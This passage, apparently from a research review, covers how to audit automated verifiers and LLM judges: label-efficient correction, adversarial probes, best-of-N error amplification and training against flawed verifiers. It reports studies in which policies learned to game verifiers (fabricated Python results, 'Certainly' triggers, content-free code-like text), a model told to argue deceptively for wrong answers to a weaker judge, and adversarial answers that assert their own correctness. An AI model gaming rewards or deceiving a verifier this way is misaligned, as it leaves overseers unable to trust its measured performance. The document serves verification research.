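The pessimistic results for judges come partly from the choice of correction. With randomly drawn labels and unlimited judge decisions, Rogan–Gladen makes each label worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²) human-only labels, while PPI++ makes it worth 1/(1 − ρ²), exactly one more. The difference arises because Rogan–Gladen uses the labels only to measure the judge and ignores their direct information about the model's accuracy. It therefore saves labels only if ρ² is above 0.5, which a judge can achieve only if it is more accurate than the model. Lee and colleagues and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* both use Rogan–Gladen. In the latter, Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but the method needed four times as many labels as having people check the answers directly. PPI++ would have needed fewer labels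 than direct checking, but by at most 20%.

The large savings in the last two rows of the table are consistent with the factor-of-two limit because the limit applies to neither study. Merlo and colleagues saved labels by stratifying, without uneven sampling, but they estimate the judge's own error, whereas the limit concerns estimates of the score of a model the judge evaluates. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro sampled likely errors more often, and the limit assumes uniform sampling. Uneven sampling sometimes saves little. Kim finds that varying the human sampling rate between two groups saves only about 2% to 13% of labels when a judge is already used to correct the estimate.

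When estimating a false-accept rate, nearly all the labels should go to accepted outputs, and this is where the difference between correcting and sampling matters most. In the running example, 98.7% of accepted outputs are correct, so a second judge would have to be wrong on fewer than 1.3% of them to cut the number of labels needed by more than half. With a judge that misjudges 5% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, PPI++ would reduce the number of labels needed by only 18%. But the same judge would flag about 6% of the accepted outputs, including 95% of the wrong ones. Dividing the labels equally between flagged and unflagged outputs would reduce the variance of the estimated wrong share by 81%.

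This large reduction helps much less if the deployer needs an upper confidence bound. With 1,000 labels, the auditor would check 500 unflagged outputs and probably find no errors, but the error rate among unflagged outputs could still be as high as 0.6%. The upper bound on the wrong share of accepted outputs would then be about 2%, roughly what 1,000 random labels would give.

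## What adversarial probes show and what they cannot show

An auditor who suspects a particular weakness can test for it directly instead of waiting for a random sample to expose it. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's wrong leap-year functions checks only divisibility by four. A random audit would go through 1,000 wrong functions, on average, to reach the first one. An engineer who notices that the tests include no century year can write that function in a minute and see it pass. The function is an adversarial probe, an output that someone builds or searches for because the verifier is likely to judge it wrongly. One probe that the verifier misjudges proves that the verifier can fail. The failure rate on a set of probes is harder to interpret, because the auditor chose the set.

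### Three ways to build a probe

| Construction | How the auditor gets a probe | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Edits a correct output so that it stays correct or becomes wrong | The edit itself |
| Fuzzing by category | Generates many outputs for each kind of mistake on a list | The category, or a stricter verifier |
| Search | Tries outputs, keeps those the verifier misjudges and varies them | A trusted check outside the verifier |

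An auditor can edit a correct answer to make new probes without labelling each one by hand. If 1/2 is the correct answer to a problem, then 0.5 is correct too, and a verifier that rejects it has made a false reject. Adding one to a correct whole number gives a wrong answer if the problem has only one answer, so a verifier that accepts the result has made a false accept. Only the starting answer needs a trusted label, so one reference answer and 40 edits yield 40 labelled probes.

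In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) tested the ARE verifier, which compares an AI agent's actions with a reference sequence. They edited the reference actions in ways known to keep them valid or make them invalid, then checked that the verifier accepted the valid ones and rejected the invalid ones. These tests are quick to run, but the team warns that they catch only anticipated behaviour and that the edited actions may not resemble a real agent's, so they also had people label records of real agents' actions. A different kind of failure appeared when the team used an early version of the verifier as a reward in training. The agent learned to send elaborate code-like text with no useful content, and the language model inside the verifier accepted it. The team fixed the problem by adding a check on the style of messages.

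Labels by construction can also cover degrees of quality. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of access-control decisions. The rules apply to only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which facts determine each decision. The team wrote explanations that cite all the relevant facts, some of them, or irrelevant ones as well, and calculated the true score of each. With so few situations, an auditor can check them all instead of sampling. A verifier with one rule missing decided up to 10.1% of all situations wrongly, depending on which rule it was.

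Fuzzing gives up some of this certainty for variety, since a generator can produce hundreds of outputs for each category of mistake. Search also uses the verifier's decisions as feedback. Its labels must come from another source, because the audit is testing whether the verifier accepts the right outputs.

### When an edit does not have its intended effect

Changing the notation in an arithmetic problem preserves its meaning by a mathematical identity, but rewording a sentence can accidentally change its meaning and the correct label. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) tests models with reworded sentences, and keeps a rewording only if a second language model finds that the original and reworded sentences imply each other. This filter is approximate, so some of the labels will be wrong.

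Edits meant to break an output have the opposite problem, because some turn out to be harmless. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested the verifiers of two benchmarks for AI agents that operate software. In 48 AppWorld tasks, one edit repeated the last change to stored data at the end of a correct run. The verifier passed 39 of the 48 edited runs, an apparent false-accept rate of 81%. But an independent check of the application's change counters showed that the repetition had added nothing in 33 of the 48 runs. The verifier passed 6 of the other 15, so its false-accept rate on edits that had an effect was 40%.

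*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) includes this precaution in its definition of a probe. The researchers made small faulty changes to correct GPU kernels to test the official check of KernelBench, a benchmark for kernels written by language models. After removing duplicates and changes with no effect, they had 8,253 altered kernels. They counted a kernel as wrong only if they could find a valid input on which it failed, which left 7,384. The official check missed 1,248 of those, or 16.9%. The other 869 might be harmless or might be wrong in ways that no test input revealed. If all 869 were wrong, the check would have missed 25.7%.

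### Correct answers that maths checkers reject

In the largest audit by rewriting, *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers of mathematical answers: two configurations of the math-verify library, a string normaliser, and a cascade that compares answers as strings, then as numbers, then as symbolic expressions. Xin started from 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, applied 43 kinds of edit, and collected 307,420 verdicts.

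The first results column below shows Xin's main measure, the share of correct rewrites each checker accepted in the categories it is supposed to handle. The second, calculated from the published counts, covers the same 31,266 rewrites for every checker.

| Checker | Accepted, claimed categories | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
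| math-verify, LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| math-verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 41.7% |

Leaving out unclaimed categories is fair to the software's developers, but a deployer whose policy produces answers in those categories needs the second column, where the string normaliser no longer leads the cascade. The two settings of math-verify gave different results on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a benchmark score can depend heavily on a setting that papers seldom report.

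Trivial changes to whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures in the LaTeX setting. Adding a full stop to a correct answer could be enough for the checker to reject it. Earlier accounts had blamed the difficulty of parsing mathematical notation. Xin's choice of edits explains part of the 93.0%, because half of all the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation. But the checker rejected 37.2% of those rewrites and only about 2.8% of the others, so it is more sensitive to these changes.

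The overall reject rate, by contrast, depends on the mix of rewrites. If whitespace and punctuation edits made up 5% of the rewrites instead of half, the LaTeX setting would reject about 4.5% of all rewrites instead of 20.1%. Xin acknowledges that real outputs do not contain these variants in equal proportions and does not estimate the effect on any model's score.

These rewrites are all correct, so they can reveal false rejects but not false accepts. A checker that accepted everything would score 100%. To look for false accepts, Xin used a separate set of numerical answers that were off by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The cascade accepted 206 of the 1,287 it judged, or 16.0%.

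The 16.0% is the share of Xin's reference answers in the set that are 10,000 or more. The cascade treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than about one part in 10,000, so it accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference was that large and none when it was smaller. An auditor with only smaller numbers would have seen no errors in 1,081 probes. The zero-error bound for random probes would then put the false-accept rate below 0.28%, although the cascade accepts every off-by-one answer when the reference is larger.

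### Fuzzing, and why coverage belongs beside the error rate

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) looked for false accepts directly. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for maths answers, tool calls (structured requests that an AI system sends to other software) and short programs. The faults were ordinary, such as reading the wrong part of an answer, ignoring unexpected fields or running too few tests. A fuzzer generated wrong outputs for each category of mistake, and a stricter verifier judged the same outputs for comparison.

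| Faulty verifier | Wrong outputs per run | False-accept rate, mean of 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Maths answers | 120 | 0.832 |
| Tool calls | 500 | 0.869 |
| Programs | 100 | 0.557 |

The stricter verifiers accepted none of these outputs. Ray planted the faults and aimed the probes at them, so the high rates show that the fuzzer works but provide little evidence about verifiers in general. Replaying some of the maths and tool-call cases on existing open-source software gave much lower rates.

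| Existing verifier | Wrong outputs accepted | All probes it could parse | Wrong outputs accepted, of those parsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 90 of 100 | 10 of 50 |
| Final-answer checker based on SymPy | 0 of 60 | 76 of 100 | 0 of 36 |
| jsonschema, for tool calls | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | no data |

All ten of math-verify's errors came from one category, in which the right value appears in the text but isn't marked as the final answer. Ray counts these answers as wrong because the stricter verifier requires the marking. A deployer whose task has no such requirement might count them as correct.

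The second column of figures is coverage, the share of probes that the verifier actually judges. The jsonschema validator could not parse any of the 80 strings, so it never compared a tool call with the rules. The zero-error formula would give an upper bound of 3.7% for 0 errors in 80 probes, even though the validator had judged none of them. The validator might still accept a wrong call in a format it can read. A few correct calls in the same format as the probes would have exposed the problem, because the validator would have rejected those too.

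Coverage also changes the comparison between the two maths checkers. Both accepted all 40 correct answers. Of the 60 wrong answers, the SymPy-based checker failed to parse 24 and math-verify failed to parse 10. The SymPy-based checker accepted no wrong answers partly because it parses fewer formats. This narrower coverage may suit a deployer who controls the output format, but it could cause more false rejects elsewhere.

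Xin found the same distinction on the rejecting side. The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite that it managed to judge, and fell short only on 3,967 rewrites where it crashed or returned no verdict. The counts imply that the string normaliser rejected nearly all of those rewrites. A deployer who treats a crash as a rejection would see little difference between the two failures, but a programmer would have to fix the cascade's parser and the normaliser's comparison rule.

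### What the accept rate on such a set means

The accept rate on a set of wrong probes is also a weighted average of the accept rates for each category. In a random sample, the weights depend on how often the policy makes each kind of mistake, but here the auditor sets them by choosing how many probes to make in each category. The auditor can therefore move the overall rate anywhere between the lowest and highest category rates without changing the verifier.

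In Ray's tool-call test, the faulty verifier accepted about seven eighths of the wrong outputs. The counts are consistent with eight equally common categories of mistake, seven of which the verifier accepted every time. If the fuzzer had included a ninth, equally common category that the verifier always rejected, the rate would have been 78%. Ray's 95% interval of 0.863 to 0.875 reflects only how the rate varies when the same fuzzer runs again, not how it depends on the choice of categories.

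The mix matters just as much for faults that nobody aimed at a known weakness. Du and colleagues report how many wrong kernels of each kind the official check missed:

| Kind of fault | Wrong kernels | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | 271 | 78.6% |

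The overall miss rate of 16.9% is low partly because simple arithmetic changes are easy to generate in bulk and make up 45% of the set. With equal weight on all six kinds, the miss rate would be 27.9%. Neither mix represents the errors a particular kernel-writing model makes.

Once an auditor searches for probes that succeed, the success rate no longer reflects even a fixed mix of probes. In Ray's held-out tests, 51% of all maths probes, 89% of tool-call probes and 53% of program probes passed the faulty verifier but failed the strict one. Ray then kept the successful probes and varied them. After one round, all three rates were 100%, although the verifiers had not changed.

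A confirmed false accept proves that the failure exists, and a deterministic verifier will repeat it whenever it is given the same output. It does not show whether the policy ever produces that output. In one group of tasks in Abrich's audit, AppWorld's tests missed a duplicate payment request. AppWorld's published agent runs, which came from other tasks, include 249 that create a payment request, and 29 of those repeat one. All 29 failed the tests, so this kind of mistake accounted for none of the 89 passes.

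Abrich states that the audit's counts do not estimate prevalence and that estimating a rate requires a declared sampling frame. One way to estimate a rate is to label a random sample of the policy's wrong outputs by category, then weight the adversarial probes' category rates by each category's share of that sample. The estimate is reliable only if the probes in each category are about as hard for the verifier as the policy's own mistakes and the categories cover all of those mistakes.

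### Deceptive arguments and the limits of two strategies

An adversary facing a verifier that reads arguments has a very large choice of moves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested this case using the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended answers, and a smaller language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it and decided whether to accept them. In a "naive" condition, Sonnet had the right answer but was told to argue for a plausible wrong one. In a "strategic" condition, it was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence.

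The same two models had also done ordinary runs, in which the first model gave the answer it thought was right. The verifier's decisions on the first model's honest mistakes in those runs, counting only answers accepted without revision, are a useful comparison.

| Wrong answers | Accepted |
|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, naive deception | 12 of 198 (6.1%) |
| GPQA Diamond, strategic deception | 18 of 198 (9.1%) |
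| GPQA Diamond, honest mistakes | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, honest mistakes | 134 of 417 (32.1%) |

The difference between the two deceptive strategies could easily be chance (p = 0.307). Zhang and colleagues don't treat either rate as an upper bound on how often a false claim can pass, because such a bound would have to hold for every strategy an adversary might use, and they tried only two. The 18 successes do support the claim, at 95% confidence, that an adversary can fool this verifier on at least about 6% of such questions, and a better strategy can only raise that figure.

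The lower half of the table gives reason to doubt that adversarial probes are always harder than ordinary ones. On GPQA Diamond, the verifier accepted a larger share of honest mistakes than of deliberate deceptions. The gap is uncertain because there were only 47 honest mistakes, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 28%. It could plausibly be due to the choice of questions, since the deceptive runs covered all 198 questions, including easy ones on which the verifier could spot a wrong answer, while honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the verifier accepted nearly a third of honest mistakes.

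### "It survived adversarial probing, so it is reliable"

Benchmark papers often report that a verifier passed every hostile test. *The Endless Exam* (2026), a collection of open-ended mathematical construction problems, reports that its verifiers rejected all deliberately invalid test cases, and that they agreed with exhaustive checks on some small problems. To get from a clean result of this kind to the conclusion that a verifier is reliable, one needs four premises:

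1. The probes were wrong, and the verifier judged them.
2. The search was strong enough to find a failure of the kinds it looked for.
3. The search was broad enough to include the kinds of failure that matter.
4. A verifier that survives such a search makes few errors in use.

The auditor can check the first premise directly by confirming the labels independently and reporting coverage. The audit's own tools also need checking. Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, calls an acceptance a "vacuous pass" if the intended check was absent, was bypassed or examined nothing. Hill found several vacuous passes in a verifier of evidence files, and also recorded seven occasions on which the tools for measuring that verifier reported success while measuring nothing.

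Adversarial probes are often limited by the strength of the attacker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of tests for software repairs. An attacker with a single attempt got a known-wrong repair past the tests on 18.4% of tasks, while one that could keep trying succeeded on 28.5%. If the second attacker succeeded on every task where the first did, then the first failed on about a third of the tasks where the second succeeded. The survey also covers judges that developers had retrained to resist known hostile inputs. A further search found new inputs that those judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

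Even a large set of probes can miss a kind of error that it does not include. Besides adding unrequested changes, Abrich planted omissions and wrong values in otherwise correct runs, and submitted correct runs of one task to the verifier of another. Across both benchmarks, the verifiers rejected 2,941 of these 2,950 runs, and the nine they passed were harmless. But when Abrich filled in a form field that the task had not mentioned, WorkArena's verifier, called once after submission, passed all 36 of the runs that yielded valid evidence. Testing thousands more omissions would not have exposed this fault. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026), which tests language models that judge changes to programs, accordingly limits its robustness result to the specific edits it used.

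The fourth premise fails most clearly for a verifier that rejects everything, because no search can find a false accept. Even a useful verifier can accept few adversarial probes and still accept many ordinary mistakes, as the honest errors on GPQA Diamond suggest.

The best reply concedes that surviving a search is no proof and argues that it can still be strong evidence, if the search would probably have succeeded against a faulty verifier. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the verifier has a failure of the relevant kind, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the failure exists is:

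*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

An auditor can estimate *s* by breaking the verifier on purpose and counting how often the probes detect the fault. Hill did this by disabling the verifier's rejection rules one at a time. The table applies the formula to Hill's counts, assuming a 50% prior probability that one rule is faulty and an equal chance that it is any given rule.

| Probe set | Disabled rules it detected | Chance of a faulty rule after a clean result |
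|---|---|---|
| 16 tampered files | 10 of 112 | 48% |
| Those files and the full test suite | 37 of 112 | 40% |
| The same, with tests for known flaws added | 39 of 119 | 40% |
| The same, with tests aimed at each rule | 112 of 119 | 6% |

A clean result from the 16 tampered files should hardly change anyone's mind about the verifier, although Hill wrote them to prove that it could reject bad evidence. Tests for flaws that people had already found added almost no information. Only the systematic set made a clean result informative. This is one author's measurement of one system, but the method can be used on other verifiers. Ray's search passes a similar check, since it found a failure in the faulty maths and tool-call verifiers within four attempts in all 100 trials of each.

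The reply holds only to the extent that the planted faults resemble real ones. Disabling a rule cannot test for a rule that nobody wrote, and one of the four forgeries that Hill found by hand exploited a missing rule. WorkArena's verifier did have a check for unrequested fields, but the evidence that check needed was usually gone by the time the verifier ran. The reply also supports only a claim about whether certain failures exist, so measuring the error rate in use still takes random probes. How long to keep searching depends partly on the budget.

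A claim that covers every adversary needs an argument about how the verifier works. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule with 100 listed requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one requirement and the verifier checks one at random, the schedule has at most a 99% chance of passing. If the verifier makes 299 independent random checks and carries out each one correctly, the chance of passing them all is below 5%. These bounds hold whatever strategy an adversary uses, because the randomness is in the verifier's choice of checks.

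A mathematical proof about the verifier's code can go further still. *Keel* (2026) presents a proof checker for small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel, and its developers proved that it never accepts an invalid proof step. They also fed altered proofs to Keel and to an existing checker. This exposed five bugs in the existing checker, two of which no other method had found. When the existing checker accepted a step that Keel rejected, the developers had to read the step by hand, because it might have been valid but outside Keel's specification. They tested Keel as well because the proof assumes that the compiled program behaves like the mathematical model of its code, and only running the program can test that assumption.

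## What an audit predicts when outputs are selected or trained to pass

Suppose two verifiers accept every correct output and 1% of wrong ones. The noisy verifier accepts each wrong output with an independent 1% chance. The patterned verifier accepts a wrong output only if it contains a recognisable pattern, such as a single bracket in place of an answer, and 1% of the policy's wrong outputs contain it. If an auditor runs each verifier once on 1,000 random wrong outputs, the number of false accepts has the same distribution for both, with an average of ten, so an audit that records only the rate can't distinguish them.

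The two verifiers differ once a policy trains against them. Training makes an output more likely if it earns more reward than the policy's other outputs. With the noisy verifier, no kind of wrong output earns more on average than any other, so the policy can't learn to exploit the errors and the false-accept rate stays at 1%. The patterned verifier gives the pattern full reward every time. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of producing the pattern by 1.1 on tasks the policy cannot solve. The pattern's share of outputs on those tasks then grows from 1% to 50% after 49 updates and to 99% after 97.

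Reading the ten false accepts would show whether they have something in common. The auditor can also rerun the verifier on them without new labels. The patterned verifier would accept all ten again, while the noisy one would have a 90% chance of accepting none. But a rerun only shows whether the errors repeat. A unit-test suite gives the same verdict every time, whether or not its errors form a pattern that a policy could learn.

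### Sampling until something passes

Best-of-N selection can multiply a verifier's errors even if the policy never changes. On a task the policy cannot solve, every accepted output is wrong. If each output has an independent 1% chance of acceptance, the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of 100 is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. This holds for both verifiers if each wrong output independently has a 1% chance of containing the pattern.

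For tasks the policy can sometimes solve, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the probability that best-of-N returns a correct output. The selection rule picks at random among the accepted outputs, and the attempt fails if there are none. Let *a* be the accept rate and *c* the share of outputs that are both correct and accepted, which is (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*). Then:

probability of success = (*c* / *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*)

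The first factor is the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct, and the product cannot exceed it however large *N* is. The second factor is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the *N* outputs. The table applies the formula to the running example's verifier, which accepts 5% of incorrect outputs and rejects 5% of correct ones.

| Outputs sampled | Base error rate 20% | Base error rate 80% | Base error rate 80%, perfect verifier |
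|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 19.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 82.2% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 82.6% | 100.0% |

With a single output, the success rate is *c*, so only false rejects reduce it. With many outputs, a false reject matters little because another correct output will probably pass, and the highest achievable success rate depends on false accepts. In data from software-repair agents, Iyengar found that filtering repairs through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved in one attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs.

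The table assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose instead that a base error rate of 20% means the policy always solves 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. With one output per task, 1.3% of accepted outputs are wrong, as before. With ten outputs per task, the verifier accepts at least one wrong output on 40% of the unsolvable tasks, and 9.1% of the answers returned are wrong. With 100 outputs per task, 19.9% of the answers returned are wrong. An audit of single outputs would give an estimate of 1.3% in all three cases.

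Real tasks lie between these extremes. In data that Iyengar analysed, the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged a 27% success rate per attempt on competition mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

### The same average with a different spread

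False-accept rates also vary across tasks, which changes what an average of 1% implies. In the table below, every wrong output on a given task has the same chance of passing each run of the verifier, and the policy cannot solve any of the tasks.

| How the 1% is spread | Tasks with a false accept in 100 outputs | Wrong outputs that pass two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every task | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10% on a tenth of tasks, zero on the rest | 10% | 0.1% |
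| 100% on a hundredth of tasks, zero on the rest | 1% | 1% |

Concentrating the errors on a few tasks limits the damage from repeated sampling, because most tasks never produce a false accept. It also makes repeated checking less useful, because the same wrong outputs keep passing. An audit with one probe per task gives the same distribution of results in all three cases. That design estimates the average false-accept rate efficiently, but measuring how much that rate varies between tasks requires at least two wrong outputs from some tasks.

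Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analyses repeated checking, where a system returns an output only if the verifier accepts it on every run. Let α be the chance that one run accepts a particular wrong output. The share of wrong outputs that survive *k* runs is the average of α^*k*, which is larger than the *k*th power of the average α unless α is the same for all wrong outputs. Each run mostly removes the outputs that are easy to reject, so the ones left for later runs are those most likely to pass.

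In Han's numerical example, half of all outputs are wrong, the average α is 30%, and two decisions on the same wrong output have a correlation of 0.3. After five runs, 4.7% of surviving outputs are wrong. If errors were independent, it would be 0.24%, about a twentieth as many. After ten runs, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times as many as if errors were independent.

Two runs per wrong output are enough to estimate the correlation. If m₁ is the share of single runs that accept and m₂ is the share of wrong outputs that pass both, then:

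correlation = (m₂ − m₁²) / (m₁(1 − m₁))

The noisy verifier has m₂ = 0.0001 and a correlation of zero, while the patterned one has m₂ = 0.01 and a correlation of one. Finding outputs that the verifier never rejects is harder. In Han's simulations, five runs per output could barely distinguish wrong outputs that always pass from ones that pass 97% of the time, but fifty runs separated them. Repeated checking can eventually remove only the second kind. The theory has so far been tested only on simulated data.

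Iyengar's analysis of eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems supports the general point. At least six of the eight accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Replacing one call with a majority vote of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the GPQA science questions, however, using nine calls raised best-of-64 success by 4.8 percentage points. A forecast based on average judge error rates predicted a gain of 10.0 points, while one that used each task's own error rates predicted 4.6.

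A verifier's average false-accept rate also depends on which model produces the outputs. Across 17 models that wrote short Python programs, the tests' false-accept rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model accuracy was 0.97. An audit on one model's outputs can therefore badly underestimate the share of a stronger model's errors that will pass.

### When random errors are tolerable

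Two papers seem to disagree about how much verifier error training can withstand. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports small losses at double-digit error rates. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) finds that a verifier with a low initial error rate can ruin a policy.

Both use training methods that sample a group of outputs for each task and compare their rewards. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

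Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, they inverted every test result for a whole group with probability *p*, drawing afresh each time a task came up. Inverting all the rewards reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is:

(1 − *p*) × *A* + *p* × (−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*) × *A*

At *p* = 20%, the average signal keeps its correct direction and 60% of its original strength. Late in training, the average test score was within 1 percentage point of the clean run's 89.0% at every tested rate up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The results don't establish that the true loss at 20% is at most 1 point, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 40% and above, performance dropped substantially. The penalty for badly formatted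 answers was left uncorrupted, so the policy received some reliable feedback at every noise level.

At an error rate of 10%, inverting individual test results lowered the peak score from 90.0% with clean training to 85.4%, while inverting whole groups lowered it only to 89.1%. Individual errors can change which output in a group looks best, while whole-group errors either preserve the ranking or reverse it completely.

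If errors are random and independent across outputs, the expected reward is 1 − *r* for a correct output and *f* for a wrong one. The difference, *J* = 1 − *r* − *f*, measures how strongly the verifier favours correct outputs and is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested the effect of *J* by randomly flipping the true decisions in code training. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that a positive *J* slowed learning or lowered the final accuracy, *J* = 0 stopped learning, and a negative *J* caused collapse. Accuracy also depended on the type of error. At *J* = 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false rejects and 14.6% when most were false accepts, compared with 20.8% for a perfect verifier.

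### When the policy can learn the error

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic verifier errors on the same task, adding and subtracting decimal numbers. A program can check these answers exactly, so they could plant any error in the verifier and still measure true accuracy. Two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, began with roughly 20% of their answers correct. The table shows their accuracy on new problems after training.

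| Error planted in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
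| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training against a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than training against one that accepted any output containing a particular word. When that word was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and invent the result of running it, so its answers became nearly always wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the policy usually wrote it before its ordinary working and kept much of its accuracy, but it stopped improving once nearly every output earned full reward.

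To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated a pattern's conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that outputs containing the pattern would have under a perfect verifier, and it is positive if they tend to be better than the rest of their group. The team then trained OLMo3-7B against verifiers that each accepted one three-word phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the results:

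| Phrase always accepted | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

The last two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but the policy learned the common phrase and dropped the rare one. Since about 80% of outputs were wrong before training, a verifier that accepts "reason step by" starts with a false-accept rate of at most about 16%. Random false accepts at a rate of 20% left both models above 80% accuracy. The exact values are uncertain because each phrase had only one training run, but the gap between 0.02 and 0.89 is very large.

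The comparison confirms the thought experiment, but the policy must produce the pattern often enough for training to reinforce it, and the verifier must reward it reliably. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python" during training, and the same faulty verifier did not harm it. When the verifier accepted "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the flaw and learned almost normally. A correct answer then received twice as much reward on average as a wrong one containing the word.

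The distinction between random and systematic errors therefore explains most of the apparent conflict. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors on every encounter, so their policy had no persistent weakness to learn, and they state that these experiments do not model one. Their runs with language models as verifiers are consistent with this explanation. The peak test score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The smaller verifier's reward kept rising after the true score began to fall. The two verifiers also had different error rates, so this comparison alone does not show that a learnable pattern caused the worse result.

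But systematic errors are not always more harmful than random ones. Systematic false rejects often did little harm, because the policy could avoid the rejected form. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. False accepts that depended on an answer's length were also hard to exploit and mostly slowed training. The leaky unit tests in Zhang's study rewarded many wrong programs without measurably harming performance on new tasks. Random errors can also be harmful, depending on the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which randomly reversing the rewards for 40% of questions lowered one model's mathematics score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, while another model collapsed at 30%.

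To predict damage from training, an audit has to describe the errors a verifier accepts as well as count them. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers their verifier accepted, leaving only values above the correct one or only values below it. The initial false-accept rate fell, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the verifier now rewarded errors in only one direction.

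### Good accuracy on labelled outputs, poor resistance to attack

The errors in those experiments were artificial. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested existing mathematics verifiers on labelled outputs and adversarial probes, then used some of those verifiers in training. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 outputs, which came from four collections of problems, and its labels agreed closely with human judgments on a sample of 1,000.

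A rule-based checker made the first decision, and a language model reviewed only the answers the checker rejected. The team compared the models on these rejected answers. They also wrote 13 types of adversarial answer, including meaningless text, empty symbols such as a single bracket, and prefixes asserting that the answer was correct. They paired one example of each type with each of 471 problems, giving 6,123 probes per verifier.

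The table gives results for four verifiers. The false-accept rates on labelled outputs are approximate, calculated from the published precision and recall, and the share of correct answers in each collection.

| Verifier | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong labelled outputs accepted | Prefixes accepted | Empty symbols accepted | Meaningless text accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 49% | about 4% | 21.7% | 23.6% | 20.8% |
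| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | 62% | about 4% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 10.6% |
| general-verifier | 86% | about 2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 78% | about 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On labelled outputs, general-verifier and xVerify had similar false-accept rates, and general-verifier accepted more of the correct answers. But it also accepted about a fifth of the prefixes and meaningless texts, while xVerify accepted almost none. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the fact that xVerify outputs only a decision, while the other three verifiers write out reasoning first, which gives an adversarial answer more chance to influence the result.

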